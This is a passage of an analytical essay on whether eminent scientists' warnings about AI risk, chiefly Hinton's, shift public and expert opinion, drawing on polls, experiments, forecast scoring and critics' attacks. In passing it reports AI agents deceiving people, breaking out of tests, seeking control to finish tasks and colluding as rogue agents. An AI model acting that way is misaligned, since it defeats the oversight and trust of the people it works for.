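Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

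The method ranks messages against one another, so the message in last place may still persuade people. The people who ran the test work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, but their result is more credible because it went against a message that many in their own movement prefer. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement signed by Hinton and Bengio, even though the statement got plenty of coverage. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

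Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender objected in 2023 that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

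This is strong evidence that an individual reader can hold both worries. It doesn't settle whether the two worries compete for journalists' and ministers' limited time.

### Polls before and after the warnings

The American public was already more pessimistic than AI researchers before the warnings of September 2026. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo News and YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

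By the autumn of 2026 most Americans also wanted AI to develop more slowly. An Associated Press and NORC poll from September found that 64% thought it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which 55% to 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Few wanted the ban that Hinton and Bengio had supported, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

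These five polls were worded differently, so they can't show how much opinion moved after Coxon's resignation or Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Pew Research Center, however, has asked Americans the same question for several years. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings during this rise, but most people also first heard about or tried ChatGPT then. The figure did not rise further after their later warnings, including those Hinton gave as a Nobel laureate.

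Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American towns, cities and counties over almost the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports responses from 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
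| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| It will be positive | 37% | 22% |

These are large changes for a single year, and AI researchers' estimate of the danger stayed the same over that time. The officials knew much less about AI than the researchers did, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Like the newcomers at Harvard, they had few settled opinions. But they were probably responding to more than talk of extinction, because the measures they supported most, stricter data privacy rules and retraining for workers, had little to do with Hinton's warning.

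Hatz and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, since both came after the first survey. The dates of the second survey could partly separate them. Hinton's departure was already news when the survey began, but the extinction statement came out on 30 May, while it was under way. If officials who answered in June were more worried than those who answered in May, ChatGPT could hardly be the reason, because it was available to both groups. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who reply late to a survey may differ from those who reply early.

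### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies isolates the effect of a famous name. Russell's passage differed from the others in its argument as well as its author, and the Harvard audience heard only one speaker. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the eminence of the author while people read the same warning about AI. In 2022 a reader suggested such an experiment to Gates, which would have involved swapping the names on the essays. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but did not expect to have the money or the access to researchers to run it.

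The experiment with Vernon Smith's finance paper shows how to test the effect of a famous name without lying to anyone, because both people it named had written the paper. The appeal that Hinton, Bengio and 22 others published in October 2023 could be used in the same way, since some of its authors were early in their careers. Everyone would read the same passage from it. One group would be told that Hinton was an author, another would see only a little-known co-author's name, and a third would see no name. A fourth would see Hinton's name and a reply from an equally eminent sceptic, because people usually see such warnings alongside replies of that kind.

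A study testing whether warnings change researchers' views would need to be much larger than Field's. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a point on Field's five-point scale would take about 360 people in each of four groups, or 1,440 in all. At AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, the organisers would have to invite about 9,600 researchers, roughly half the number contacted in 2023. They should ask the same questions again a month later, and record whether participants do something that takes effort, such as applying for a grant to work on safety.

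The experiment would have been more informative in early 2023. Almost every AI researcher now knows what Hinton thinks, so they would learn little from seeing his name on a warning, and the result would understate the effect his name had when his views were news. The organisers could avoid this problem by preparing the survey in advance and waiting for another eminent researcher to announce a change of sides.

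## Attacks on the credibility of those who warn about AI, and their replies

Hinton's opponents try to reduce the credibility his name adds to a warning, an effect that an experiment could measure. By late 2026 they were attacking the forecasts, motives and politics of people who warn about AI, and accusing them of raising the alarm too often.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, found the argument compelling at the time. He recalls that neither Sutton nor Bengio, who were on stage with Hinton, objected.

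The United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it had then, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. By that year, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55%, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

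Hinton was partly right about the software. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* why such programs did not take over the job. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and most look for a single problem in one type of scan. Regulators want much stronger evidence for programs that work without a doctor, and insurers are reluctant to cover them. Radiologists in a 2012 study spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and doctors order more scans when scans get quicker.

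In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Some evidence supports him on the direction. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which software read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44% fewer examinations to read, and the clinics found 29% more cancers without more false alarms.

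But better image analysis would not have justified Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Gans separates that advice from Hinton's prediction that software would read scans, which was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depended on things Hinton knew much less about. American radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, and the country is already short of them. If hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, the shortage would now be worse.

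Hinton may be making the same mistake again. In August 2026 he told an audience in Las Vegas that paralegal work was "more or less disappearing" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, expects the number of paralegals to stay about the same until 2034.

### Huang and the 10%

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, used the radiology forecast to attack Hinton's warnings about extinction. In September 2026 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that "all of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called the 10% chance "not grounded on science". "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he described the number as a famous scientist's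 intuition, which misleads the public because it seems authoritative.

Huang's claim about Hinton's predictions is false. Hinton backed neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues doubted them. In 2023 he argued that AI systems would seek control to finish the jobs people gave them, and OpenAI's agents did something like this three years later. He told *The Guardian* in October that people used to dismiss rogue agents that talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He has also made errors in both directions. His forecast of when software would replace radiologists was too early, but until 2023 he thought human-level AI was much further off than he does now.

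Huang has a stronger case about the number, and Hinton largely agrees with him. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He has also given different numbers. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). But the headline of Alpañés' interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), quotes him as saying 1%, a week after he had used 10% in *The Guardian*.

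Journalists also differ on which event his 10% to 20% estimate refers to. Some say human extinction, while others say machines taking control or the collapse of society. Machines could take control without killing everyone, so these outcomes should have different probabilities.

Huang made his own forecast that month, telling CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks earlier he had said AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. A forecast of exactly 0% needs more evidence than one of 10%, because it leaves no room for error. Huang's forecast also doesn't contradict the one Hinton gave the BBC, since Huang's ends in 2030 and Hinton's runs to 2054.

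Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The analogy isn't evidence for the 10% figure, which Huang disputes, but it does illustrate why the exact figure may matter less than it seems. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the burden of the precaution. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad for a passenger as missing the bus, the passenger should stay off whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.1%, so the decision is the same whether that chance is 1% or 10%.

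However, the comparison makes the precaution look like a small sacrifice, because a passenger can usually wait for the next bus. A country that stopped developing AI would give up benefits such as better medicine, and other countries might continue.

### Scoring a forecast of 10%

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so they are not wrong if it doesn't. But if they give 10% to many events, others can check whether about one in ten happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, each forecaster gives the same probability to all of 100 possible disasters.

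| Probability given to each disaster | Score if 10 of the 100 happen | Score if 1 happens | Score if none happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0981 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The forecaster who said 10% does best if ten disasters happen, but does worse than the one who said 0% if one or none happens. Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating, because the score is best, on average, when they give the probability they really believe.

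Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left afterwards to say that Hinton had been right. Suppose a listener thinks that 0% and 10% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by some date. If the date passes safely, the listener's confidence in 0% should rise only from 50% to about 53% (1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53). Even if a forecaster's 10% estimates were accurate, it would take 29 independent forecasts before the chance that none came true fell below 5% (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

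People can learn more from smaller forecasts that come due sooner. *¿Peligro para la humanidad?* (El Destape, 2026) reports that Hinton said a major AI accident could happen before the end of 2026 or during 2027. His examples were a cyberattack that causes a huge blackout and a failure that shuts down the financial system for a week. He compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a similar warning in November. At the end of 2027, anyone will be able to check whether such an accident has happened, and they could score the forecast if Hinton put a probability on it.

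### Crying wolf

Some critics think that people who warn about AI are using up the public's trust with false alarms, like the boy who cried wolf. An anonymous website, Boys Who Cried AI, lists failed predictions, including Hinton's about radiologists, but a list of failures can't show how often anyone is right.

False alarms can do damage. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were then false alarms, but forecasters still issued them because missing a tornado is far worse than making people take shelter unnecessarily. Similarly, someone who rightly warns about every danger with a 10% chance will, on average, give nine false alarms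 for each real one.

Eminent scientists' past warnings have a mixed record. Rowland and Molina were right about ozone, Hansen was right about warming, and the Franck group was right that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. But the dangers that Berg's group feared from recombinant DNA turned out to be minimal, and the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires did not do the damage Sagan had feared. In AI, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

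These are the cases people remember, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. But the scientists who were right about ozone and warming relied on chemistry and physics that others could check piece by piece, while Sagan relied on a guess about how high the smoke would rise. In 2023 the case for extinction from AI was closer to Sagan's because it was mostly argument. Since then researchers have seen agents deceive people and break out of tests, which supports some steps of the argument but not the final step to extinction.

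Hinton had worked on AI for about 40 years before he began to campaign about its dangers, so he doesn't much resemble the boy who cried wolf. Fei-Fei Li raised a different objection on stage with him in Las Vegas, saying that fear doesn't help people learn or help policymakers make rational policy. That could be true even if the danger were real. Hinton answered that there was a lot to worry about, and that there could be problems unless people worried now.

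### Who gains from the warnings

In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. About a year later, he made the same charge against Amodei's proposals.

There is a good economic argument for the charge that warnings about AI help large companies. A safety rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million. Amir Hajian of Arteria AI, a Toronto start-up, told Brownell in 2023 that talk of doom looked like a way for large companies to build a "moat". In August 2026 Ng said that the companies which had warned of extinction were lobbying for laws against open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so they compete with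 the models those companies sell.

The companies' behaviour fits the theory only in part. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's bill SB 1047, although its cost threshold would have spared most start-ups. The waiting period Amodei proposes would also slow the leading companies first, but a leader might still welcome it because slowing everyone makes it harder for others to catch up.

Some critics think frightening claims about AI are simply advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone, many people saw either a blunder or fear marketing weeks before Anthropic's share offering. On PBS's *Amanpour & Company* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the industry of "doom trolling". Huang said AI leaders who warn of doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They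 must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

Amodei was writing about AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so increasing its sales can't have been his original motive, though it could be part of his motive now. But warnings that a product could kill people may put off customers, even those who like to hear that it is powerful, and they also attract regulators. American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks, so the warnings in Anthropic's share documents are weak evidence about its leaders' motives.

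The charge of self-interest fits Amodei better than it fits Hinton, who is retired and has only speeches to sell. Hinton was also an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models, so strict AI rules could cost him money. Bengio falls somewhere between them. His organization, LawZero, is a non-profit, but its grants depend on people believing that AI is dangerous, much as a medical charity depends on concern about a disease. Still, he is one of the most cited scientists alive and could have raised money for almost any AI research.

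Huang's motives are open to the same question. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and a slowdown would cut its sales.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Brownell traced the funding of the groups behind the open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funds Russell's centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given OpenAI $30 million and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. It also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much good as they can.

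The Future of Life Institute replied that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either campaign group and was not an effective altruist. Brownell didn't mention that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, or that Moskovitz invested too.

The money helps to explain how small organisations could gather many signatures quickly. It can't explain why Hinton changed his mind, since he didn't need a grant. It probably has more effect on younger researchers. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Brownell that academics are "always craving funding", and that the money had probably influenced some junior ones who moved into the field. But Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to insist on agreement, since Mousa worked there when her article explaining why Hinton was wrong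 about radiologists appeared.

Opponents of regulation have wealthy backers as well. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Hinton on President Trump

On 13 October 2026, Hinton joined some 400 scientists in asking for an international body on containment. The same day, *The Guardian* published an interview in which he called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said that Trump understood "almost nothing" about AI. The following week he told *El País* that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy. In the spring he had joked to a New York audience that he would give up his Nobel prize if Trump's presidency turned out to be a bad dream, according to Fortune (2026).

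Franck's 1961 warning to Szilard about scientists who claim political expertise applies here. Hinton is well qualified to judge what Trump understands about AI, but a prize for work on neural networks gives him no special authority on whether a president is senile or a democracy is ending. However, he wants governments to regulate AI, and he can hardly ask for that without criticising politicians who refuse. He also has as much right as anyone to an opinion about an election.

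The insult was poorly timed, because the scientists' letter contained a narrow technical request that people of any party could support. Republicans who read about Hinton that day may have noticed the insult first. In the Warwick experiment, political posts somewhat reduced the credibility of fictional academics. The public already knows Hinton, so the effect may be smaller for him, but nobody has measured it.

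### What the warnings cost

Hinton and Russell kept receiving honours after they warned publicly about AI. Hinton won his Nobel prize 17 months after leaving Google, when he was already the "front man of alarm", as Confino (2024) calls him in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. The prize was for work from the 1980s, so it shows only that the warnings did not disqualify him. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021 and won the research excellence award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2022. That award is better evidence of what colleagues think, because it comes from his own field.

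The judges of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering honoured both researchers who warn about AI and sceptics of those warnings for the same advance. Hinton and Bengio shared the prize with LeCun, Li, Huang, Hopfield and Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally.

Hinton still gets speaking invitations and access to politicians. In 2026 he spoke in New York, Las Vegas and Tenerife, and Ma describes his briefing for senators. His influence on the Trump administration is probably small because, as Scribner notes, Trump's enthusiasm for fast development is closer to Huang's view. But Trump held that view before Hinton insulted him.

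Some people think less of Hinton. A doctor in training wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton was notorious in medicine for his radiology forecast and had gained a reputation as an alarmist. Sutton, one of his peers, said he was disappointed in both Hinton and Bengio, though LeCun and Ng stayed friends with them. No study has measured whether either man lost co-authors or students.

Sceptics have also made forecasts that failed. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT and its successors soon answered such questions correctly. LeCun still thinks that text alone is not enough, and he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying another approach. He now calls any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI a wild guess, but thinks it much less likely than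 a nuclear holocaust. Ng made a forecast that people will also be able to check when he said in August 2026 that he saw no plausible way for AI, for many decades, to match people's accumulated knowledge of their own situation.

Neither LeCun's mistake nor Hinton's radiology forecast visibly harmed their reputations. The sceptics also have an advantage in arguments about extinction, because each year without a disaster makes them look right, even if the danger is real.

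A study of retractions may help explain why the failed forecasts did so little harm to the forecasters' reputations. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), by Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, examined American biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted. Other scientists cited these researchers' earlier, unretracted papers about 10% less than those of similar colleagues without a retraction. Eminent researchers suffered a larger loss than less eminent ones when the cause was fraud or other misconduct, but the study found no evidence that eminence made a difference when the cause was an honest mistake.

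A forecast made on a conference stage differs from a published result, and citations measure whether scientists use someone's past work, not whether they heed that person's warnings. But if colleagues judge forecasts much as they judge published results, Hinton's error about radiologists should harm his reputation only modestly, especially since he has admitted part of it. Evidence that he or Amodei had warned of dangers they didn't believe in would do much more damage, and would hurt them more than it would hurt someone obscure. Their critics therefore have good reason to attack their motives as well as their forecasts. Huang, Sacks and Ng have all done so, but none has produced evidence that Hinton or Amodei doesn't believe the warnings.
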